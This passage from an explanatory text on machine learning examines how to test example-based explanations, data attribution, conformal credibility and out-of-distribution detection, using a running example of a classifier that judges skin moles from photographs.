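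"Exact" refers to the effect of a very small change in weight. MAGIC estimates the effect of deletion by extrapolating from that small change, and on the nine moles it would give 0.333, not 0.5. The error grows with the amount of data removed. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured a correlation of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 after removing 1% of the training pictures and 0.78 after removing 5%.

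One backward pass covers all the training examples but only one new input. This can be the faster approach when only one verdict is disputed. Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC at explaining one CIFAR-10 picture, because those methods do most of their work in advance. But a clinic that sees hundreds of moles a day can't spend several training runs' worth of computation on each one. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduce the number of passes by running them on combinations of inputs and estimating the individual results. With 100 passes for 500 pictures, their best method reached a correlation of 0.45 after 1% of the data was removed, half of what 500 separate passes achieved.

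MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data must have a small and steady effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also finds that the validity of the scores depends on the training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out what the network learned in those steps. If someone else trained the network, MAGIC can cover only the hospital's own fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows, and switching to stored gradients when there are many predictions to explain.

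## Testing whether the cited examples carry the prediction

A dermatologist who sees five photographs under a classifier's verdict can ask whether they are sufficient and whether they are necessary, whichever method selected them. They are sufficient if those five alone would give the same verdict, and necessary if the verdict would change without them.

In the earlier vote among five moles, "malignant" got a share of 0.66. Removing the nearest mole lowers the share to 0.49 and flips the label to "benign", so that mole was necessary. Removing the second-nearest mole, also malignant, lowers the share only to 0.53, and removing the most distant one lowers it to 0.64. Neither is necessary by itself, but removing both lowers the share to 0.499, just enough to flip the label, which a test that removes one example at a time would miss.

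### How many voters reproduce the verdict

Sufficiency in a single case means very little, because a malignant mole used as the only example always gives the label "malignant". A better test is to count how often, across many new cases, the nearest few examples give the same label as the full vote. Card, Zhang and Smith did this in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, where every training example contributes to the vote on every case. The table shows the percentage of predictions that the nearest examples reproduced.

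| Dataset | Number of labels | Nearest 1 | Nearest 5 | Nearest 10 | Nearest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | 2 | 85 | 91 | 93 | 96 |
| Covertype | 7 | 76 | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Consumer loans | 2 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Pictures of clothing | 10 | 95 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Small colour photographs | 10 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 2 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
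| Programming questions | 20 | 81 | 84 | 85 | 89 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 95 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Product reviews | 5 | 78 | 87 | 90 | 94 |

On most of these datasets, five examples would nearly always give the same label as the full vote. On Covertype, they would give a different label for almost a quarter of the predictions, and even a hundred examples would not fix that. The number of examples worth showing therefore depends on the data, and a builder has to measure it. The percentages measure only whether the labels match, not whether the probabilities do. The nearest example alone always gives its own label a probability of 100%, whatever the full vote gives.

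Card, Zhang and Smith also consider a stricter standard, under which the examples shown must determine the predicted label regardless of how all the others are labeled. In the five-mole vote, the two nearest moles meet this standard because their combined weight is 1.646 and the other three total only 1.043. In the real datasets, a short list usually agrees with the full vote, but most predictions needed a substantial proportion of the training set to meet the stricter standard, because thousands of distant examples with tiny weights could together outvote a few near ones.

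A short list can also reduce faithfulness or accuracy, a trade-off that Su and colleagues describe. When the nearest few examples disagree with the full vote, they suggest showing the nearest few whose majority matches the prediction. In the earlier eleven-to-nine vote, three of the five nearest moles were benign, so the program would replace one of the benign moles with a malignant one from further away. This makes the screen less confusing, but a fair test of whether the cited examples are sufficient for the prediction has to use the unfiltered neighbours, because the program chose the filtered ones to agree with it.

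### Ten documents to explain a language model's answer

An ordinary network can't run on five training examples. The direct test of sufficiency would be to train a new network on those five alone, and a language model trained on ten documents could not write a sentence. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, use a calculation with gradients instead. They measure how well a blend of the cited documents' gradients reproduces the gradient of the answer that needs explaining:

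score = 10 log₁₀ (average ‖*g*‖² ÷ average ‖*g* − Σ *tᵢgᵢ*‖²)

Here *g* is the gradient for the answer, *gᵢ* is the gradient for cited document *i*, and *tᵢ* is that document's share of the blend. The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. A program finds the shares that fit best, then adjusts them so that none is negative and they add up to 1. Without this adjustment, two irrelevant documents could cancel each other out.

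The score is in decibels. At 0, the blend has the same squared error as a list of zeros. At +10, its error is a tenth of that, and at −10 it is ten times as large.

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights, from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, on a large collection of instructions and answers. They picked ten of 86,600 training documents to explain each of 1,000 test cases. DataInf ranked the documents by an approximation of influence functions, LESS by how similar their gradients were to the test case's, and BM25, a standard search formula, by the words they shared with the test case.

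| Ten documents shown | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ranked (most influential, or most word overlap) | −22.87 | −22.28 | +22.24 |
| Those that should help the answer most | −21.52 | −21.81 | – |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Lowest ranked | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

By this measure, the most influential documents explain the answers much worse than random documents do, and a search that doesn't use the model does best. Part of the problem is that the top of a ranking often contains near-duplicates. Schoenegger and Roth therefore tried picking documents that also represent the rest of the top hundred. This raised the score for word-overlap search to +30, but the influence-based selections still scored well below random.

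Some of the gap may come from the size of the gradients. Suppose a cited document's gradient points in exactly the right direction but is ten times too long. With its share fixed at 1, the blend can't shrink it, so the squared error is 9² = 81 times the baseline and the score is about −19. Influence estimates tend to rank outliers with large gradients highly, so the cited documents would score badly here even if their gradients pointed in good directions. The lowest-ranked documents probably score near zero because their gradients are too short to add much error, so they beat random documents without explaining anything. Schoenegger and Roth leave the exact cause of the low scores open.

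They also checked the score by training each model for one more step on the selected documents and measuring how much more likely its original answer became than after a step on random documents. The correlation between the score and this gain was only 0.09 over all selections, but 0.58 among those that scored above 0. The score seems useful for telling whether a selection is relevant at all, and for ranking the relevant ones.

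A document can be relevant without having contributed to the answer. A document that the model never trained on could get a high score, since anyone can compute a gradient for it. So could a training document whose content the model had already learned from others. Schoenegger and Roth therefore treat relevance as necessary for faithfulness, not as a measure of it. The low scores also don't prove that the influence estimates are wrong, because an outlier may have changed the model.

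### Removing the voters

Testing necessity is straightforward in a voting classifier, because anyone can delete examples from the archive and repeat the vote. For each prediction, Su and colleagues looked for a set of training examples whose removal would change it. Their program lists the examples that share the predicted label, removes them in batches starting with the nearest, and stops when the predicted label changes. Then it tries to shrink the removed set. For comparison, they ran two earlier methods that put a linear classifier on the same embeddings and estimate which examples to remove. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which removal changed the predicted label and the median number of examples removed in those cases.

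| Classifier and method | Toxic language: changed (%) | Median removed | Sentence pairs: changed (%) | Median removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 100 | 211 | 100 | 77.5 |
| Cluster centres | 100 | 6,377 | 100 | 140,523 |
| Decision tree | 12.0 | 24 | 3.2 | 89 |
| Linear classifier, influence functions | 27.1 | 51 | 0.4 | 76,446.5 |
| Linear classifier, step-by-step estimate | 26.5 | 33 | 0.1 | 2 |

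The gap between 100% and 27% is less decisive than it looks because it mostly compares checking with predicting. The nearest-neighbour program repeats the vote after each removal until the label changes, which must happen eventually. The influence-based methods have to select the full set of examples before any are removed. They were also designed for tasks with two labels, and the sentence pairs have three, which probably explains why they almost always failed there.

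For half of the toxic-language predictions, the program had to remove at least 211 of the 6,980 training statements, or about 3%, to change the answer. A screen with five neighbours would show only a small part of that set, and deleting those five usually wouldn't change the answer. But Su and colleagues point out that a large set can be a sign of a robust classifier, since no small group of examples determines the answer.

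Removal tests that require retraining the network also need a control, because deleting any 200 examples leaves less training data. *Attributing Cohen's d* (2026), a study of training data for medical age estimates, recommends repeating the test with the same number of randomly chosen examples and the same random seeds, then reporting the difference between the two results.

### Voter and teacher

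A more basic limit of the wrapper-box experiment is that its embeddings came from a network trained on the examples the program later removed. Su and colleagues did not retrain the network without those examples.

In such a system, each training example can affect predictions in two ways. A photograph votes on the classification of a new mole when their embeddings are close. It also helped set the network's weights during training, and those weights determine every embedding, including the new mole's. Deleting the photograph from the archive removes its vote but leaves its effect on the weights.

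The difference can reverse the result of a test. When the nearest of the five moles is removed from the archive, "malignant" falls to 0.49 and loses. If the hospital also retrains the network without that mole, the embeddings could shift slightly, so that the squared distance to the second malignant mole shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 and the squared distance to the nearest benign mole grows from 0.5 to 0.7. With the other two distances unchanged, "malignant" gets 0.54 and wins again, so the whole system can reach its original verdict without the removed mole, even though the vote on the original embeddings needed it.

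A faithful vote therefore shows only the last step of the decision. The five moles shown did count toward the prediction with the weights given, but which five were nearest depends on what the network learned from the whole training set, including many photographs that are never shown.

A photograph can affect a prediction both by training the network and by voting from the archive. A hospital could separate these roles by removing the photograph from only the archive, then only the training data, and then both. This requires retraining the network, which takes a lot of compute, and the randomness of training makes the photograph's effect harder to measure. The hospital could avoid retraining by using a network trained entirely on other pictures. Its own photographs would then affect predictions only through their votes, so deleting them from the archive would test their whole effect. However,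 a network that never trained on moles may separate them less well.

### Influence estimates against retraining

Influence methods try to estimate how a training example affected the model, so the natural test is to delete examples and retrain. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, did this with networks of increasing size. They ranked training examples once by estimated influence and once by the measured effect of removing them, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

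For a tiny network that sorted irises by species, the correlation was 0.97 when it trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. For the handwritten digit that each network found hardest, the correlation was 0.87 in a network of 2,600 weights and 0.22 in ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. ResNet-50's correlation was a little higher on CIFAR-10, at 0.36. On ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15 for both of the pictures tested. Basu and colleagues checked mainly the examples with the highest estimates, except in the digit test on the smallest network, where they also tried lower-ranked examples and found worse agreement. Agreement might well have been worse for lower-ranked examples in the other tests too.

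The measured effects were themselves unreliable. To save time, Basu and colleagues briefly continued training the finished network without the example instead of retraining from scratch. When they continued training on ImageNet for two passes with no picture missing, the penalty on one test picture fell by 0.679. One picture among 1.2 million could hardly have an effect that large, so the low correlation on ImageNet is weak evidence of how good the estimates are.

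Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are fairly accurate but answer a different question. They divide the gap between estimates and retraining into five parts:

- *Starting point*: the formula describes a small move away from the finished weights, while retraining from scratch may arrive at quite different ones.
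- *Damping*: the term that makes the Hessian usable also holds the weights close to where they were.
- *Unfinished training*: further training changes a network even when no example is missing.
- *Extrapolation*: the formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- *Approximate solution*: programs only approximate the calculation with the Hessian.

In every task that Bae and colleagues tried, the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training caused most of the gap. They then defined a quantity that leaves those three out, the proximal Bregman response. It comes from choosing new weights *θ* that minimise

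(1/*n*) Σ *D*(new prediction, old prediction) − (1/*n*) *L*(*z*) + (*λ*/2) ‖*θ* − *θ*(old)‖²

The *D* terms penalise changes in training-set predictions, the middle term rewards a worse fit to example *z*, and the last term penalises moving the weights. In effect, the calculation removes what the existing network learned from one example while changing as little else as possible. The table gives the rank correlation of influence estimates on handwritten digits with the result of this calculation and with the results of two kinds of retraining.

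| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each experiment removed only 20 examples, chosen at random, so the individual figures are rough, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large to be chance. *Forgetting* an example is a reasonable target for someone looking for wrong labels, and Bae and colleagues show that it works for that. But a patient can't learn from it whether the verdict would have been "benign" if a certain photograph had never been in the training set, and the first column shows that the estimates are almost no help with that question.

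Later researchers adopted the new target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets its estimates this way, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the approach as a response to the original formula's poor results in practice.

Estimates are more accurate when they predict the effect of removing many examples at once. The standard test, which Quirke and colleagues used, is to retrain the model on random subsets, each often containing half the data. On GPT-2, Vary and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.464 for EK-FAC, averaged over ten trained copies of the model. The averaging may partly explain why this is higher than the 0.26 that Quirke and colleagues found.

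Randomness in training lowers such scores even for a perfect method. Vary and colleagues use a formula from 1904 to work out by how much:

measured correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise ratio ÷ runs per subset)

The noise ratio is the variance from training randomness divided by the variance from the choice of data. For CIFAR-10 the ratio is 3.43, so a perfect method would score 0.48 after one run per subset and 0.77 after five. For GPT-2 the ratio is 0.39, and a perfect method would score 0.96 after five runs, so noise explains very little of EK-FAC's shortfall there. Estimating the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correcting for it gives equally accurate results with between a fifth and a half of the retraining.

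A user who looks at one cited document needs to know the effect of that document alone. *LoRIF* reports a careful test of this on GPT-2, which involved training on 1,024 passages, removing 50 of them one at a time, and repeating everything with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total. LoGRA, a method that compresses gradients to save storage, reached a rank correlation of 0.36, which is clearly better than chance but far too weak to establish that any particular passage mattered.

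Methods that trace the whole training run are much more accurate. *MathaMAGICal* tested one by removing 1% of the data at a time from four stretches of a language model's training. The median correlation with retraining results was 0.99 in three stretches and 0.86 in the one where the model first became accurate at the task. However, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cautions that retraining results are noisy enough that a method may match them better without getting better at retrieving the right documents.

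A hospital using one of the methods that need less computation should treat a high influence score as a lead to investigate. If a prediction matters enough, someone can retrain the classifier several times with and without the cited photograph and see whether the label changes.

### Checks that need no retraining of the data's influence

Some tests require little enough computation to run on every system. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, applied three of them to 14 ways of ranking training examples, using pictures, text and tables.

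One test replaces the trained network with an untrained one with random weights. If the ranking of the training examples stays much the same, it can't reflect what the network learned. Another test checks whether the top-ranked example has the predicted label. For a third test, Hanawa and colleagues merged a dataset's categories at random into two large classes, trained a network on those, and checked whether the top example came from the same original category as the input. A frog would be weak evidence for a prediction about a cat, even if both belonged to the same large class.

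| Ranking by | Depends on the trained network | Same label (%) | Same original category (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| Distance between last-layer embeddings | Yes | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Direction of embeddings from all layers | Not reliably | 87.1 | 73.8 |
| Influence functions | Yes | 37.2 | 30.9 |
| RelatIF | Yes | 77.9 | 65.9 |
| Product of gradients | Yes | 70.1 | 40.3 |
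| Direction of gradients | Yes | 99.6 | 75.3 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend comparing the directions of gradients, which did best. Influence functions did badly because they ranked the same few outliers highest for inputs of every class.

These tests can expose a bad method, but passing them is only weak evidence that a method is good. A program that shuffled the archive in an order computed from the network's weights would pass the random-weights test, even though its citations would be worthless. The near-perfect 99.6% also comes partly from how gradients are calculated, because a gradient depends on the example's label. For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that two examples with the same label always have prediction errors that point in broadly the same direction, which favours examples with the predicted label whether or not they influenced the prediction.

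Failing the label test doesn't prove that a citation is unfaithful, either. In the nine-mole model, smooth benign moles helped produce the verdict "malignant". Hanawa and colleagues present the two label tests as checks of plausibility, since users tend to distrust a system whose explanations seem implausible.

### Prototypes that did not decide the answer

In a prototype network, each prototype contributes its similarity to the input multiplied by a weight, so anyone can check a citation by calculating how much the cited prototype contributed to the prediction. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran this check on language models in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* and found two faults.

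ProtoTEx and a similar system, proto-lm, choose which prototypes to show by similarity, ignoring the weights. Suppose one prototype has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and another has a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 4. Their contributions are 0.9 and 2.0, but the user sees the first. Negative weights make the prediction even harder to interpret, because a class can then win mainly through evidence against its rivals.

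The other fault, already noted in ProtoTEx, is the gap between a prototype and the training text shown for it. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured this gap in both systems on two datasets and found that it was above zero for every prototype.

Their repair ranks prototypes by actual contribution, allows only positive weights, and replaces each prototype with the embedding of its nearest training text, as ProtoPNet does with patches. They conclude that this does not compromise performance, which holds on average for proto-lm and ProtoPatient, which gained 0.72 and 0.64 percentage points. But ProtoTEx lost 2.94 points on average, and in one version its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 77.6% to 63.1%. For that version, the training texts were evidently poor substitutes for the prototypes they replaced.

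### Changing the citations but not the verdict

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to cheat. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) examines how a tiny change to a new input can alter which training examples appear influential. An influence score multiplies two lists of numbers, one that depends only on the training example and one that is the gradient for the new input, which changes with the input's pixels.

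Suppose two training photographs have the fixed lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the gradient for a new mole is (0.51, 0.49). The first photograph ranks higher. If someone alters the mole's picture so that the gradient becomes (0.49, 0.51), the second ranks higher. The paper's calculation for a simple network shows that this sensitivity grows with the number of inputs. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a large shift in the gradient.

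With post-hoc attribution, replacing the cited moles can leave the label unchanged, because separate calculations pick the citations and the label. A voting classifier uses the same distances for both, so replacing the cited moles also changes the vote. The label can still stay the same if the new neighbours have the same label as the old ones. Similarly, ProtoPNet still classified the bird correctly after Hoffmann and colleagues moved its head match to the stomach.

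Someone who can add to the training data could also manipulate which examples are cited. A few examples with large gradients can top the influence ranking for almost any input, so a single mislabelled photograph might displace better evidence for many patients. Methods that compare only the directions of gradients should be less vulnerable to this.

A hospital can check the picture for tampering by adding slight random noise to several copies and computing the citations for each. If the verdict stays the same while the cited photographs keep changing, the dermatologist should not rely on any one set of them. Stable citations are only mildly reassuring, because a careful attacker could choose a change that still works after noise is added.

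## Using the amount of support as a warning sign

A voting classifier can give the same probability of malignancy for a mole that closely resembles its stored examples and for one that resembles none of them. In the earlier vote among five moles, adding 4 to every squared distance leaves the share for "malignant" at 0.66 but reduces the weight behind it from 1.78 to 0.033. The share stays the same because the classifier divides by the total weight, which removes the information about how close the examples were. A softmax does the same.

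Probabilities near one half are especially hard to interpret. The archive may have hundreds of moles like this one, half of them malignant, or it may have none like it. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, show the problem with two clusters of artificial data, one for each label, and an input halfway between them. As the clusters move together, the input gains more nearby examples and their labels become more mixed, but the softmax output stays at 50%.

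They propose measuring how easily a made-up label would change the model. The program fine-tunes the model on the new input with that label and records how much the label's probability rises. They call this rise formability. A similar test works for the five-mole vote. Suppose we add the new mole to the archive, labelled "benign", with a weight of 1. In the original vote, the share for "benign" rises from 0.34 to 0.52. In the vote with the larger distances, it rises from 0.34 to 0.97, because there is almost no other evidence.

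### From total weight to credibility

A weight of 0.033 means little by itself, because the scale of the distances depends on how training spread out the embeddings. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, compares it with the weights of cases whose labels are known. In *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, Card, Zhang and Smith use it as follows:

1. Before training, set aside some labelled examples as a calibration set.
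2. Choose a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse an input fits a label. Theirs is the total weight of the stored examples with that label, with a minus sign in front.
3. Compute the score of each calibration example for its true label.
4. For a new input, compute the score for every possible label. A label's p-value is the fraction of calibration examples that fit their true labels no better than the input fits this one.
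5. Output the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-largest p-value is its confidence.

Suppose the hospital has 100 calibration moles. The counts in this table are invented.

| New mole and label | Weight behind the label | Calibration moles with no more weight | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mole, malignant | 1.78 | 60 | 0.60 |
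| Original mole, benign | 0.91 | 22 | 0.22 |
| Distant mole, malignant | 0.033 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Distant mole, benign | 0.017 | 2 | 0.02 |

Credibility is 0.60 for the original mole and 0.03 for the distant one. But confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.98, because the distant mole has even less support for "benign" than for "malignant". A dermatologist who saw only the confidence would trust the wrong prediction more.

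Conformal prediction can also return a set of labels instead of a single label. The user picks an error rate, and the set contains every label whose p-value is above it. At 5%, the original mole's set contains both labels and the distant mole's set is empty. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) uses these sets to define confidence differently. Its confidence score is highest when the set contains exactly one label, so an empty set lowers it. The paper's system flags an input as unlike its training data when both confidence and credibility are below a threshold.

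### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set leaves out the true label no more often than the chosen error rate. This guarantee holds only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Random draws from the same source meet this condition.

The proof ranks the new mole among the 100 calibration moles by the support for their true labels. The new mole is equally likely to take any of the 101 places, so the chance that it is among the lowest five is 5 in 101, just under 5%. The proof holds for any nonconformity score, although a poor one produces larger sets. Strictly, the p-value has to count the new case too, so 3 out of 100 becomes 4 out of 101. The simpler fraction in step 4 leaves the new case out, so the error rate at a setting of 5% could be as high as 6 in 101. *Classification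 with Reject Option* (2025) describes a "smoothed" version whose error rate exactly equals the chosen one.

The guarantee is an average over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new case. As *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) points out, it does not hold for a particular calibration set or input. If a rare melanoma makes up 2% of cases, the prediction sets could leave out the right label for all of them and still meet the 5% limit.

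The guarantee also no longer holds when the source of the data changes, for example when the hospital buys a new camera or starts seeing patients from another region. Reusing the calibration set can break the condition too. Card, Zhang and Smith also used their calibration set to decide when to stop training, although their error rates on pictures of clothing stayed close to the targets.

With a score like theirs, ordinary cases have credibilities spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so a credibility of 0.60 is unremarkable and does not mean the label has a 60% chance of being right. The guarantee does limit false alarms. A prediction's credibility is never lower than the p-value of the true label, so at most about 5% of cases from the same source can have a credibility below 0.05. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs a threshold will miss, so builders have to test that.

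### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Card, Zhang and Smith trained classifiers on pictures of clothing and then showed them handwritten digits. Neural networks often give high probabilities to such inputs, and the kernel vote did too. Credibility was low for most digits whether it was computed from the kernel vote's total weight or from an ordinary network's softmax probability, but the scores based on total weight were closer to zero.

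The difference was much larger on Covertype, the tabular dataset with seven categories. When one category was left out of training and used to test the classifiers, the mean credibility was 0.9 with softmax probabilities and 0.2 with total weight. A softmax probability generally rises as an input moves away from the boundary between labels, so an input far beyond the training data can seem like an extreme example of one label. Total weight falls as the input moves away from the training examples in any direction. The drawback was that total weight produced slightly more prediction sets with several labels.

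A label with low support can still be correct. The kernel vote correctly classified one test picture of wide-legged trousers and cited pictures that looked similar. The weights were low because most trousers in the training data have narrow legs.

Papernot and McDaniel used their count of disagreeing neighbours across all layers as the nonconformity score. They compared the resulting average credibility on unfamiliar inputs with the same network's average softmax probability.

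| Trained on | Tested on | Mean credibility (%) | Mean softmax probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 6 | 33 |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9 | 31 |
| House numbers | Animals and objects | 15 | 52 |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18 | 33 |

This comparison makes credibility look better than it is, because the two scales differ. On ordinary test pictures, the softmax probability was nearly always above 80%, while credibility was much more spread out on the harder datasets. The averages also don't show how many unfamiliar inputs a given threshold would catch.

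Their score also doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are. It uses the 75 nearest in each layer, so adding 4 to every squared distance would leave the credibility unchanged. The only warning is disagreement among the neighbours' labels, so an unfamiliar mole whose distant neighbours all happened to be malignant would get high credibility.

Prototype networks can also use weak matches as a warning. In PIP-Net, a picture that matches no prototypes should score close to zero for every class, and the model can then decline to answer. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the published results on rejecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained PIP-Nets on skin lesions and on bone X-rays, then showed them photographs of birds. The models accepted about 65% of the birds as familiar, even with more favourable thresholds than the one originally proposed, and never declined to answer. The task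 and training data differed from those in the original tests, but the result is a serious concern for anyone planning to use PIP-Net in a clinic.

### Attacks aimed at the neighbours

An adversarial input is one altered to cause a wrong answer, like the picture of a panda that a network labelled a school bus. Papernot and McDaniel hoped that neighbours at the early layers would expose such inputs, and tested this with three standard attacks on the underlying network. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures, first for the network alone and then for the vote.

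| Attack | Digits (%) | House numbers (%) | Traffic signs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 27.1 → 54.9 | 9.3 → 28.6 | 12.3 → 22.3 |
| Many small steps | 0.7 → 16.8 | 4.7 → 17.9 | 6.5 → 13.6 |
| Search for a minimal change | 0.7 → 94.4 | 4.7 → 80.5 | 3.0 → 74.5 |

The vote recovered most of the labels after the third attack but few after the second. Most of its remaining errors had low credibility, so a credibility threshold could have flagged many of them.

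These attacks targeted the network, but an attacker who knows that the answer depends on the neighbours can try to change which neighbours are found. Papernot and McDaniel did this by altering a picture until its first-layer output resembled that of a picture from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of the digits and 70.0% of the house numbers. They considered this encouraging because the successful pictures were ambiguous to people or visibly showed a different number.

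Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found a much stronger attack. Attack programs usually follow a slope towards the wrong answer, but a neighbour vote has no useful slope because a training example is either among the 75 nearest or it isn't. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this yes-or-no rule with a smooth curve that changes from 0 to 1 around the typical distance of the 75th neighbour. The program could then move a picture closer to many examples of the wrong class at every layer at once.

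In their tests on handwritten digits, the attack could change each pixel by at most a fifth of the range from black to white. It lowered accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44%, while Papernot and McDaniel's own attack, under the same limit, lowered it only to 88.91%. With a limit of three tenths, the first attack lowered accuracy to zero.

Credibility caught many of these altered digits but not enough. A threshold of 0.1 let through 28% of the successful attacks at the smaller limit and 43% at the larger one. It also rejected so many normal digits that accuracy on them dropped to 91.15%, which is poor for such an easy task. The attacker had full access to the network and its training data but didn't try to raise credibility, and one who did could probably get more pictures past the threshold. Sitawarin and Wagner still think credibility is a better warning than a softmax score.

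In the paper's illustration, as with the panda, most of the first layer's neighbours still had the right label after the attack, but almost all of the last layer's neighbours had the wrong one. This attack changes the label as well as the citations, unlike the one that moved a prototype's match from a bird's head to its stomach.

### Unfamiliar inputs that land close by

Distance can fail as a warning sign even without an attacker. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a large distance shows only that the network's features are unusual, not that the input is unfamiliar. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so the dogs' embeddings overlapped with the cats'. A distance-based detector scored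 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Larger networks learn more features, but this improves detection slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, giving it labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. Even with the largest DinoV2 model, trained on an enormous collection of pictures, the classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect score on a hard test. Real detectors did worse because they had no information about which features to use, and the best features for one kind of unfamiliar picture worked poorly for another.

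Their criticism also applies to formability, which shrinks with more training data. A model trained on more photographs of cats and trucks is harder to change, but dogs are still just as unfamiliar to it. Li and colleagues found that a related measure of the model's uncertainty became worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures as the training set grew.

Medical archives have a further problem because all their pictures are of the same kind. If every training picture is a close-up of skin, the features that identify it as skin don't help to separate malignant from benign, so training does little to preserve them. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on eight narrow collections, such as tissue slides, satellite images and photographs of food. They left some categories out of training, then tested the networks on those categories and on completely different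 kinds of pictures. The table shows how many familiar pictures a detector would wrongly flag if its threshold were strict enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Detector and network | Different kind of picture (%) | New category of the same kind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability, normal training | 51.3 | 73.0 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours, normal training | 35.0 | 70.3 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours, modified training | 22.7 | 68.4 |
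| Distance to class averages, normal training | 25.6 | 70.1 |
| Distance to class averages, modified training | 13.9 | 59.1 |
| Distance to class averages, DinoV2 without further training | 1.1 | 81.2 |

In the modified training, the network also has to predict what DinoV2 represents about each picture apart from its category. This preserves some features that normal training discards. DinoV2 alone almost always flags a different kind of picture, but it is the worst of these detectors at flagging a new category.

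New categories matter more to a dermatologist than unrelated images, which are unlikely to be submitted, because a dermatologist will eventually see a skin disease that the archive lacks. If these averages held for moles, a nearest-neighbour alarm that caught 95% of such diseases would also go off for about 70% of ordinary patients. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that distance-based methods give new categories of the same kind scores close to those of familiar inputs. Yang and colleagues call the problem largely unsolved.

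Showing the nearest examples of other labels may help a person notice what the score misses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a network that was trained only on the digits 0 to 5 and labelled an 8 as a 3. The screen showed the nearest 3s, which did not look much like the input, and the nearest examples of other digits. The 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s. Someone who saw only the 3s might have blamed the poor match on bad handwriting.

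### Dense clusters with the wrong label

Even a perfect measure of familiarity would not show that the label is right, because a prediction gets high support whenever many nearby examples share its label, including when that label is wrong.

Suppose a clinic recorded 300 photographs of one harmless kind of mole as malignant. A new mole of that kind would be matched to those photographs, and "malignant" would get a large total weight and a high credibility. If the calibration moles came from the same clinic, their labels would contain the same mistake. The conformal guarantee would still hold, but only for the labels the clinic records, not those a careful pathologist would give.

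Isolated mistakes are easier to find because the correctly labelled neighbours outvote them. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test pictures where the vote gave high credibility to a label other than the recorded one. Several of these pictures were plainly mislabelled, including a house number 5 labelled as a 1. This search would not find the clinic's 300 moles, because their neighbours have the same wrong label.

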